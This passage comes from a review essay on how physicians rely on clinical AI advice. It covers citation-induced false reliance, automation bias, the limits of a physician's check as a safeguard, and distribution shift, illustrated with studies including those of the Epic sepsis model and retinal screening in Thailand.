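In one case, the model predicted more side effects from the blue treatment, and nine of the 32 physicians changed treatment after learning that the model's training data contained nobody like the patient. This result was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Six physicians also talked through the case in the table's right-hand column during an interview. All six chose blue after seeing the model's predictions, and four went back to red after the disclosure. In the main study, only three of 32 had changed their choice at that point. The researchers suspect that physicians were more likely to switch in the interview because they were being observed. One of the two who stayed with blue took the warning about the training data as a good sign: "It gives me more confidence because it's being honest about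 it".

In three of the cases, Hussain and colleagues added a fourth tier, which reported whether the model could reproduce the trial's findings in a matched group of patients outside the trial. A successful replication raised the reliability ratings and a failed one lowered them, in one case from 6.8 to 5.1. When asked at the end to describe the replication test in their own words, 20 of the 32 physicians were unsure or got it wrong. The question covered only this test, so it does not show whether the physicians had understood the simpler statements about training data and accuracy.

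Physicians can make good use of a test result without understanding how the test works, as they do every day with laboratory tests, but they then depend on someone else to have judged whether the test was any good. A developer who ran a weak replication and called it a success might have raised these physicians' ratings just as much. The sample was also young and inexperienced (91% were still in training, and nobody was over 40), and the researchers recruited it in early 2023.

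### Citations as an assurance about one answer

Some assurances come with each answer instead of with the product. For example, a tool built on a language model can list the sources for its advice so the physician can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied how physicians use such citations. They built CORA, which searches guidelines and textbooks before answering a question about skin disease and then shows the passages it used.

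The study's 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. For each question, they first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to keep or change their own. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks so that a famous title could not sway the physicians.

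Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing CORA's advice, but they also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. An overall accuracy figure combines the two kinds of change, so Chanda and colleagues measured them separately, with two rates that matter for any clinical AI:

- The *adoption rate* covers cases where the physician was wrong and the AI was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to the AI's answer.
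- The *resistance rate* covers cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

Ideally, physicians would follow CORA whenever it was right (an adoption rate of 100%) and reject its answer whenever it was wrong (a resistance rate of 100%). A physician who always followed CORA would have an adoption rate of 100% and a resistance rate of zero, and one who always ignored it would have the reverse. In this study both rates were about 64%, which suggests that the physicians were exercising some judgment. The rates differed greatly depending on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

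| | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resistance rate | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians nearly always kept their own answer when they saw no support for a wrong one, but when they did see support, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage could truly have supported a wrong answer. Chanda and colleagues suggest that some passages were about the right disease or drug but lacked the evidence to settle the question.

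It was reasonable for the physicians to be guided by the citations, which were a useful signal on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the citations also made some of CORA's mistakes more convincing.

The resistance figures rest on only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the lower rate and 79% to 100% for the higher. The physicians also judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the passages generously, in which case her rating was partly a result of her trust rather than its cause. Because no group saw answers without citations, the study cannot show how much of the gain in accuracy came from the citations and how much from thinking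 about the question again.

Two other experiments support the same conclusion. Chanda and colleagues cite one in which people without medical expertise reported more trust in a language model's answers when the answers included citations, even randomly chosen ones. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of automated readings of heart tracings. Clinicians diagnosed more accurately when they could see how certain each reading was, but their performance fell when the displayed certainty was high.

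### Experiments that exist for patients but hardly for physicians

None of these experiments tested the separate effect of a claim that a developer would put in a brochure, such as an accuracy figure, a regulator's approval or an error rate. Kim and colleagues included an accuracy figure, but combined it with other details. Jackson and colleagues searched for studies published up to May 2025 on what affects clinicians' use of AI advice, and found 45 with at least 30 participants. Sharing performance figures increased trust in only one of them, a study of 35 clinicians grading brain tumours. The review does not list regulatory approval or a disclosed error rate among the factors that researchers had examined.

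The claim that developers' assurances make physicians rely more on clinical AI is under-tested, though researchers have sometimes assumed it. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, measured how far wrong AI results misled radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities without AI, and between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormalities. The researchers added that a system that seems more accurate would "presumably" influence radiologists more, which is plausible but was not one of their results. Nobody can yet say how large the effect of assurances is, or whether it is greater for wrong advice than for right advice.

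Experiments of this kind have been done with patients. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients pairs of labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heart rhythm. They varied the information on the labels and asked which device each patient preferred. Information about regulatory approval, high performance, oversight by the patient's own clinician and the AI's added value each made patients 14.1% to 19.3% more likely to trust a device. Information about how the company would manage safety risks, the part of the label closest to what a safety case contains, had less influence.

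The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* reports similar results from 3,000 American adults, who chose between imaginary medical visits. They were up to 32.5% more likely to choose a visit if its AI performed at least as well as a specialist, and 18.4% more likely if a clinician was present. FDA approval also made a visit more attractive.

These results shouldn't be taken as evidence about physicians. A patient in these surveys decides once whether to accept AI in her care, with little to go on except the label, whereas a physician decides again with every recommendation and can compare it with her own opinion. An earlier study by Kim's team offers some direct evidence of a difference. In that study, a slightly more detailed description of an AI tool made patients more comfortable with it and more confident in its use, but did very little for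 physicians.

### What reassured doctors in a Singapore clinic

Interviews can show which assurances doctors remember and what they think of them, but can't measure an assurance's effect. For *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore that had started using Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a commercial system that reads chest X-rays. If the system classified an X-ray as normal, the doctor could look at the image and send the patient home without waiting for a radiologist. A radiologist still reported on every X-ray by the following day.

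One doctor recalled learning at a briefing that the system's sensitivity was high. She said this gave her "mental reassurance that it's most likely to be normal when it's reported normal". Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the system detects, and it was 93.2% in the team's earlier validation study. For that reassurance she needed a slightly different figure, the share of "normal" results that are correct, known as the *negative predictive value*. This was 91.3% in the same study, so about one in eleven of the X-rays that the system called normal was abnormal. Like the positive predictive value, it varies with the setting and may well be higher in the clinic.

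Other doctors drew confidence from checks they had not seen. Many assumed that regulators and the institution had examined the system rigorously. One said "it seems more credible when the whole institution has put weight behind it", and trusted that his employer would have added safeguards. The assumption was largely correct here, because Singapore's regulator had approved the product and the institution had validated it locally, but the doctors would presumably have felt much the same if it had been wrong. The radiologists reassured them most. Several doctors were comfortable using the system because a specialist would look at every X-ray afterwards, so they trusted the checks around the software as much as the software itself.

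The 20 participants were volunteers at one site, and a physician interviewed them at their workplace. A member of the research team who had overseen the system's introduction sat in on two of the sessions, which may have discouraged criticism. The study also did not measure whether the doctors who felt reassured missed more abnormalities.

### Distrust, ignored advice and experience

Plenty of evidence also shows that clinicians distrust or ignore AI advice. The Singapore doctors thought the system flagged too many X-rays as abnormal, and over about ten weeks it did flag 410 of 587. Many of them preferred to wait for the radiologist before acting on an abnormal result, partly because they worried about their legal position if the system was wrong. One physician in the myeloma study said that when the model disagreed with the trial, its predictions were "easy to throw out". Kim and colleagues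 cite a review in which physicians overrode more than 90% of computer alerts about drug interactions.

In their review, Jackson and colleagues found that clinicians with negative attitudes towards AI were less likely to accept its recommendations. In four of the five studies that compared attitudes by expertise, experts trusted AI less than novices did or found it less helpful. They also describe real hospital deployments in which clinicians rejected advice that conflicted with their own judgment, so the system made no difference to patients' outcomes. This suggests that physicians don't simply believe what developers tell them.

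Distrust can also lead physicians to reject correct answers. In the skin disease study, physicians who saw no support in the citations were very good at resisting wrong answers, but they passed up 33 of the 50 right answers that would have corrected their own mistakes. An assurance that made physicians trust a good system more could therefore help patients, but it might also make physicians more likely to follow the system when it is wrong.

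Experience with a system ought to help physicians tell the difference, and the Singapore doctors said their confidence grew as the system's results matched their own readings or the radiologist's. Colleagues' stories also raised their confidence, such as one about a collapsed lung that the system had detected.

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a study in which 59 nurses and nine physicians judged AI recommendations for 21 invented patients and learned after each one whether the AI had been right. The AI was wrong 11 times, but average trust fell by only about half a point on a seven-point scale over the whole series, and in one of the two sets of cases it did not fall. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the right ones, but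 still accepted half of the wrong ones.

This was a small pilot with an online panel, and the researchers did not verify the participants' credentials, so its figures may not apply to physicians on a ward. The participants also got immediate, unambiguous feedback on every case, which most physicians lack. In Singapore, the radiologist's report provided similar feedback within a day. But a physician who follows an AI system's advice on a sepsis dose may never find out whether a different dose would have been better, so she has much less chance to correct her initial trust in the system.

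## How far a physician's check can be counted as a safeguard

A developer can admit that a system makes mistakes and still call it safe because a physician reviews each recommendation before it affects a patient. US law exempts some decision support software from FDA review based on this reasoning. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, points out that the reasoning assumes people will be "effective and consistent reviewers" of AI output, which they sometimes are not. A developer who counts the physician's check as a control against a hazard in a safety case needs evidence about physicians as well as software.

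### The physician's dilemma

Habli and colleagues describe a dilemma that limits how far the physician's check can serve as a safeguard. If she works out every dose herself, she does check the system, but it saves her little work. If she instead accepts its doses blindly, nobody has checked them.

There are options between the two they present as the only ones. A physician can notice an absurd dose without calculating her own, and some output is much easier to check than to produce. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests that this may explain why AI has helped more with some tasks than others. When software marks a spot on a mammogram, a radiologist can judge it quickly, but checking a diagnosis in a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making one.

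The trials he reviews fit this explanation, although he calls it a hypothesis. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a trial of difficult written cases, 50 physicians scored about the same with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, as without it (medians of 76% and 74%), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. A recommended sepsis dose is more like the written cases than the mammograms, because nothing on the screen shows whether the dose is right.

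The dilemma also changes what a developer has to assure. Habli and colleagues argue that nobody can assure the software in isolation, because "the system being assured now includes the clinician". Two hospitals could install identical software and get different results if only one gave its staff time to question the advice.

Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) analysed the clinician and the software together in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. They used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, an engineering method for mapping who controls what in a system and identifying how each action could cause harm if taken, omitted or mistimed. The hazards they identified include over-reliance on the software and excessive aversion to it. They found that established methods concentrate on the AI's own failures and pay little attention to how clinicians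 interpret and act on its output. Their remedy for over-reliance starts with a constraint that the clinician "must not rely too heavily" on the system. An engineer can cap the dose that software recommends, but can influence how sceptical a tired physician will be only indirectly, such as through screen design.

### Responsibility for the errors that get through

If the physician is the final check, she is also the obvious person to blame when that check fails. Habli and colleagues accept that when she makes the final decision, she meets both conditions for moral responsibility, control and understanding. But she cannot be sure that the system's recommendation reflects her clinical aims. For example, she might disregard a wildly abnormal blood result because the sample was probably faulty, while the system treats the result as real.

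Lack of control is an excuse only if recklessness didn't cause it, and ignorance is an excuse only if negligence didn't cause it. A physician who approves a tenfold overdose without looking at it therefore can't blame the system's opacity. She has a much better excuse if she approves a plausible dose that the system based on a faulty sample.

Habli and colleagues want developers and safety engineers included in judgments of accountability, but they think nobody involved, including these two groups, fully meets the two conditions. They therefore call for a new conception of moral responsibility, without saying in detail what it should be. They also note that workload and growing reliance on automation affect what a physician does with the advice. A hospital has more control over a physician's workload than she does.

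Their argument is moral rather than legal, but legal claims have begun. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first claims that identified AI as a possible factor. The article advises clinicians to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and not to accept one just because the system produced it.

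### Calculating how many errors remain

A short calculation shows what a physician's check is worth. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and *s* the share of those in which the physician would have been right on her own. Let *r* be the resistance rate, the share of those right answers that she keeps after seeing the wrong advice. She stops an AI error only if she would have been right and also keeps her answer. Assuming that a physician who starts out wrong stays wrong, the share of all cases that end in a wrong decision because of an AI error is:

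*e*(1 − *s* × *r*)

Suppose the AI is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases (*e* = 5%) and the physician alone would be right in 40 of those (*s* = 80%). If she keeps 65% of her right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones, she stops 26 errors and 24 get through, or 2.4% of all cases. If she keeps only 35%, 36 get through, or 3.6%. The skin disease study by Chanda and colleagues found rates close to 65% overall and 35% when a citation seemed to support the wrong answer.

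| Resistance rate | AI errors remaining per 1,000 cases if *s* = 80% | AI errors remaining per 1,000 cases if *s* = 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (she always gives way) | 50 | 50 |
| 35% | 36 | 41 |
| 65% | 24 | 33 |
| 100% (she never gives way) | 10 | 24 |

A developer who multiplies the system's 5% error rate by the physician's 20% to predict that only 1% of cases will go wrong (the 10 in the bottom row) is assuming that bad advice never sways the physician and that she does as well on the cases the software gets wrong as on any others. The second assumption is doubtful because some cases are hard for both. In the skin disease study, physicians on their own answered 70.8% of all questions correctly, but only 48 of the 92 (52%) on which the AI was wrong. The other 44 answers were still wrong after the physicians saw the AI's advice, so the assumption that a wrong physician stays wrong held in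 that study.

The formula leaves out the correct advice that physicians reject. Suppose the physician would be right on her own in 80% of the 950 cases where the AI is right, which leaves 190 where she needs its help. If she adopts its advice in 64% of those, the adoption rate in the same study, she would still be wrong in about 68. Adding the 24 AI errors that get past her check gives 92 wrong decisions per 1,000, compared with 200 for the physician alone and 50 for the AI alone. Although her check stops about half of the AI's errors, together they make more mistakes than the AI alone. This comparison counts all mistakes equally, but preventing one fatal overdose may be worth rejecting several small improvements.

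### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, researchers at Imperial College London placed 38 intensive care physicians in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses of fluids and vasopressors, and could revise them after seeing an AI recommendation. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and two of the six were extreme overdoses or underdoses. They told the physicians that the AI had done well on past records but that nobody had yet evaluated it prospectively. Finally, they asked the physicians whether they would stop the recommended dose if the system were about to give it automatically.

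The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion raises the first figure to 92%, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose. Physicians wanted this help in 40% of cases before they saw any advice and in 57% after they saw unsafe advice. Junior physicians asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). Senior help was therefore an important part of the safeguard, and the researchers suggest that junior doctors should perhaps use some tools only when senior help is available.

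A second person could also weaken the check. In one of the two unsafe cases each physician saw, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to talk the physician out of stopping the dose. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave way and let through an unsafe dose they had intended to stop.

These results are encouraging, but the conditions favoured the physicians. They had no time pressure, the unsafe doses were extreme, and a third of the advice was unsafe, which gave them good reason to stay alert. Each physician had also chosen her own doses before seeing the AI's. In Habli and colleagues' dilemma, this is the option that saves the physician the least work.

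The 29% rate of stopping safe advice matters more when unsafe advice is rare. If a system gave unsafe advice in 50 of 1,000 cases and physicians stopped advice at the same rates, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and 276 safe ones. Only about one objection in eight would prevent an unsafe dose. Some of the other objections might still be sensible, because a safe dose is not always the best one. But a physician who found that most of her objections were unnecessary might well start to object less often.

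*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 19 of these physicians whose eye movements the researchers managed to record. The physicians' gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. The screen also displayed four kinds of explanation, such as the patient data that had most influenced the recommendation. The physicians did not look at these significantly more when the advice was unsafe, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. They also didn't look back at the chart or monitor more often.

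The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each kind did not correlate with how much they looked at it. A developer's survey showing that physicians like the explanations therefore does not establish that they use them to catch errors.

### Errors that are harder to spot

Physicians do much worse when wrong advice looks plausible. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

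An error can be even harder to spot when the system flags nothing. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten NHS breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Both experiments used far more AI errors than a radiologist would normally see, so they are better evidence that these effects exist than of their size in practice.

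Researchers had found the same two problems in much simpler software. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017), 120 Australian medical students entered prescriptions for nine invented patients, each with one drug order that was dangerous for that patient. The software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts or none at all. When its alerts were incorrect, it missed the dangerous order and warned against a safe drug instead. The researchers told the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

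| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous order | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Interruptions and more complicated cases made no significant difference. The participants were students, so the percentages may not apply to practising physicians, but the warning to double-check did not protect the students. Drabiak cites the study as showing that correct alerts reduced both types of error by 58.8%. In the study itself, that figure is the fall in all prescribing errors, including those unrelated to the alerts. The share of students who left out a safe drug did not change significantly.

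Training may not be enough for newer systems either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received advice without errors. The other group, for whom the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases, scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

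*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, found that after physicians saw a biased answer from the model, their own answers often did not improve or got worse, even when they could read the model's reasoning. The size of the effect is very uncertain, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 7 to nearly 7,000.

### Scrutiny and skill over time

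No physician in these experiments saw more than 60 cases, but a hospital may use a system for years. Over that time, a physician's resistance rate could fall because a long run of good advice makes checking seem pointless, and her unaided accuracy could fall if she gets less practice. If *s* dropped by a fifth in the example above, from 80% to 64%, and *r* stayed at 65%, the number of AI errors getting through would rise from 24 to 29 per 1,000 cases with no change in the software.

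The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help detect polyps during colonoscopy. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, which can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

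*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%. Neither change was significant after adjustment for differences between patients, but the trial was too small to exclude a modest decline.

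Pedersen and colleagues think the difference between the two studies may be due to timing. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in their other procedures, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. This would be good news for a hospital that withdraws a system. But a physician needs her own skill as a check while the system is in use, and only the Polish study measured performance during that period.

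### Whether better design can strengthen the check

A developer could reply that an imperfect check still stops many errors and that better design could make it stop more. The first claim is well supported. The physicians in the simulation stopped most of the extreme doses, and in the worked example, physicians with a resistance rate of only 35% still prevent 14 of the 50 AI errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. They could all consult ChatGPT on six cases, but the researchers had planted serious errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings by averaging the judgments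 of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning than the group without this information (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

So design can help, though the interval is compatible with a very small benefit. The trial tested the accuracy figure and the warning light together, so it can't show which worked. The light also moves part of the checking from the physician to other AI models. If those models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make wrong advice more convincing, much as an apparently supportive citation did in the skin disease study. A developer who relies on such a light would need to show how often those models and ChatGPT are wrong together.

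Another option is to change when the physician sees the advice. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on language models as a source of second opinions, describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that compared giving the AI's opinion first with giving it second. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone. Asking the physician to commit to an answer first at least preserves an independent opinion to compare with the AI's. But it also takes time, so the dilemma that Habli and colleagues described remains.

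According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in JAMA argues that where AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, it also outperforms the two together, so human oversight could make care worse. The worked example shows how this can happen, but it assumed that the AI was wrong in only 5% of cases, and much of the evidence for AI's superiority comes from simulated examinations and written cases. If the AI were wrong in 20% of cases on a particular ward, with the other rates unchanged, the pair would make about 154 mistakes per 1,000 cases and the AI alone would make 200. A hospital therefore cannot decide whether to keep the physician's check until it knows how often the system is wrong on its own patients.

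## Why testing before use misses the clinical setting

Hospitals usually start with the developer's tests to learn how often a system is wrong. Most of these tests run the finished software on stored records, but in use the patients, equipment and staff are different. Researchers call the difference between the test cases and the cases in use *distribution shift*. Drabiak's warning that testing may leave out the clinical context applies to this shift, but also to problems that more records from more hospitals would not solve.

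### Information that never reaches the system

The AI Clinician works only from the patient's electronic record, and some of what matters in sepsis is never recorded there. For example, patients lose water through their skin and breath, and staff have no way to record these losses electronically, so the fluid balance in the chart can be wrong. Habli and colleagues warn that the system might recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged.

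Tests on old records are unlikely to expose this mistake, because the test records have the same gap as the records the system learned from. Suppose a doctor gave a patient less fluid because the patient was swollen. The record contains the small dose and the outcome but not the reason. If the system would have recommended a larger dose, nothing in the record would show that it was dangerous. Adding another 100,000 admissions to the test would not fill the gap, because their records would also leave out the reason.

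Sometimes the information a model needs arrives too late. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sells a model that warns of sepsis. The company advises hospitals to disregard the current version's scores in the first hour of a visit unless a complete blood count result is available. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this version at four US health systems. Between 9.8% and 30.1% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it before the model had given a usable score. The researchers had to leave these patients out, so the accuracy figures describe only the rest. A hospital with a slow laboratory could get less benefit from the same software.

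### A different mix of patients

As with the sepsis alert described earlier, a system's positive predictive value falls when the condition is rarer. The exact figure also depends on the system's sensitivity and its *specificity*, the share of patients without the condition whom it correctly clears:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

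Suppose a developer tests a system at a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, and a general practice then buys it, where 2% do. The system's sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both places.

| Per 1,000 patients | Specialist clinic (20%) | General practice (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
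| Positive results that are correct | 69% | 16% |

The developer's 69% was true, but a general practitioner who relied on it would be badly misled.

Sensitivity and specificity often vary from one site to another, so the practice may not be able to work out its own figure from the formula. Wong and colleagues set the Epic model's alert threshold separately at each health system so that the model detected 60% of the patients with sepsis, and then compared the other results.

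| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed who had sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland, as at the University of Michigan. MetroHealth's alerts were still more often correct because specificity was much higher there. The lower prevalence alone would have made a larger share of its alerts false. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's flagged patients would have had sepsis.

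The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients arrive with than those that develop during a complicated hospital stay, which are more common at large referral centres. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the University of Michigan reported a similar pattern for the first version of the model, which did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions at once. A hospital therefore can't correct a developer's figure just by putting its own prevalence into the formula.

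### Equipment and workflow: eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google developed software that looks for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used such a system. They found that several social and environmental factors affected both the model's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* explains that the company did this fieldwork with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health to learn how algorithms could help care, or "even inadvertently hinder" it.

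A laboratory test of this software starts with a photograph that is already on file. In a clinic, a nurse has to take a photograph that the software can grade, then explain the result and arrange any referral. An accuracy figure leaves out these steps. If the software were 95% accurate on the photographs it could grade, but could not grade 15 in every 100, only about 81 of every 100 patients would leave with a correct result. Some of the others might have to travel to a specialist even though their eyes were healthy.

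*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later prospective study, provides better evidence on screening in Thailand. Researchers used a deep-learning system on patients in a national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the system was 94.7% accurate in identifying sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 31.5% of patients, for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. So software of this kind can perform well in ordinary clinics. But retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure, and a clinic that wanted to rely on the result would have to do the same.

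### Shortcuts: the first Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals used the first version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 (0.5 is no better than chance). The 2021 study *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

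Much of the difference came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but he did not consider its definition the clinically meaningful one. Epic measured how well the score matched the cases clinicians recognised, but hospitals buy an alert to find patients with sepsis that clinicians have not yet recognised.

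The first version also used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. This allows a *shortcut*, in which a model relies on a clue that goes with the right answer in the data but is of little use in practice. For example, when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises. If the patient turns out to have sepsis, the prediction was correct, but it came after the doctor already suspected it.

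*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect by limiting the model to earlier and earlier data. According to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the model's accuracy was 62% on data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 53%, little better than chance, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model with different workflows and published evidence that it improved patients' outcomes. An alert with mediocre accuracy can still help if it makes staff act sooner, but that depends on how the hospital uses it, which the original AUC also did not measure.

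Results for the first version also varied widely. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined data from more than 900,000 patients and found an AUC of 0.65, but 99.7% of the variation between sites was beyond what chance would explain. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, AUCs in individual validations had ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

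In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which addressed the earlier criticisms and which hospitals can tune on their own past records. In the study by Wong and colleagues, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, and it beat the first version at every site. It did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) on data from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so it no longer seems to rely much on those signs.

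The score at which the model detected 60% of sepsis cases still differed between sites (14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory), so a threshold that suited one would have been wrong for the other. All four health systems had tuned the model first, so the study cannot show how it performs without tuning. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

### Predictions that change the care they describe

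Developers test a prediction model on patients whom doctors treated without it. Once doctors start using the model, they treat some patients differently, so the test data no longer describe what happens to patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a model can harm patients while its accuracy figures improve.

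In one example, a cancer centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects, so it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model uses tumour growth rate to predict survival, and it correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients who benefit most.

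In a hypothetical example, the centre used to treat everyone, and 60 of 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of 100 with fast-growing ones were alive after six months. Under the new policy, the number of survivors stays at 60 in the first group but falls to 20 in the second. Twenty more patients die, yet the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because growth rate now separates survivors from the dead more sharply. Hospital staff who monitored only the AUC would think the model was doing well.

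A model that helps patients can look inaccurate once doctors act on its predictions. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* gives the example of a model that predicts who will catch HIV so that doctors can offer them preventive drugs. If the drugs work, these patients don't catch HIV, and the predictions look wrong.

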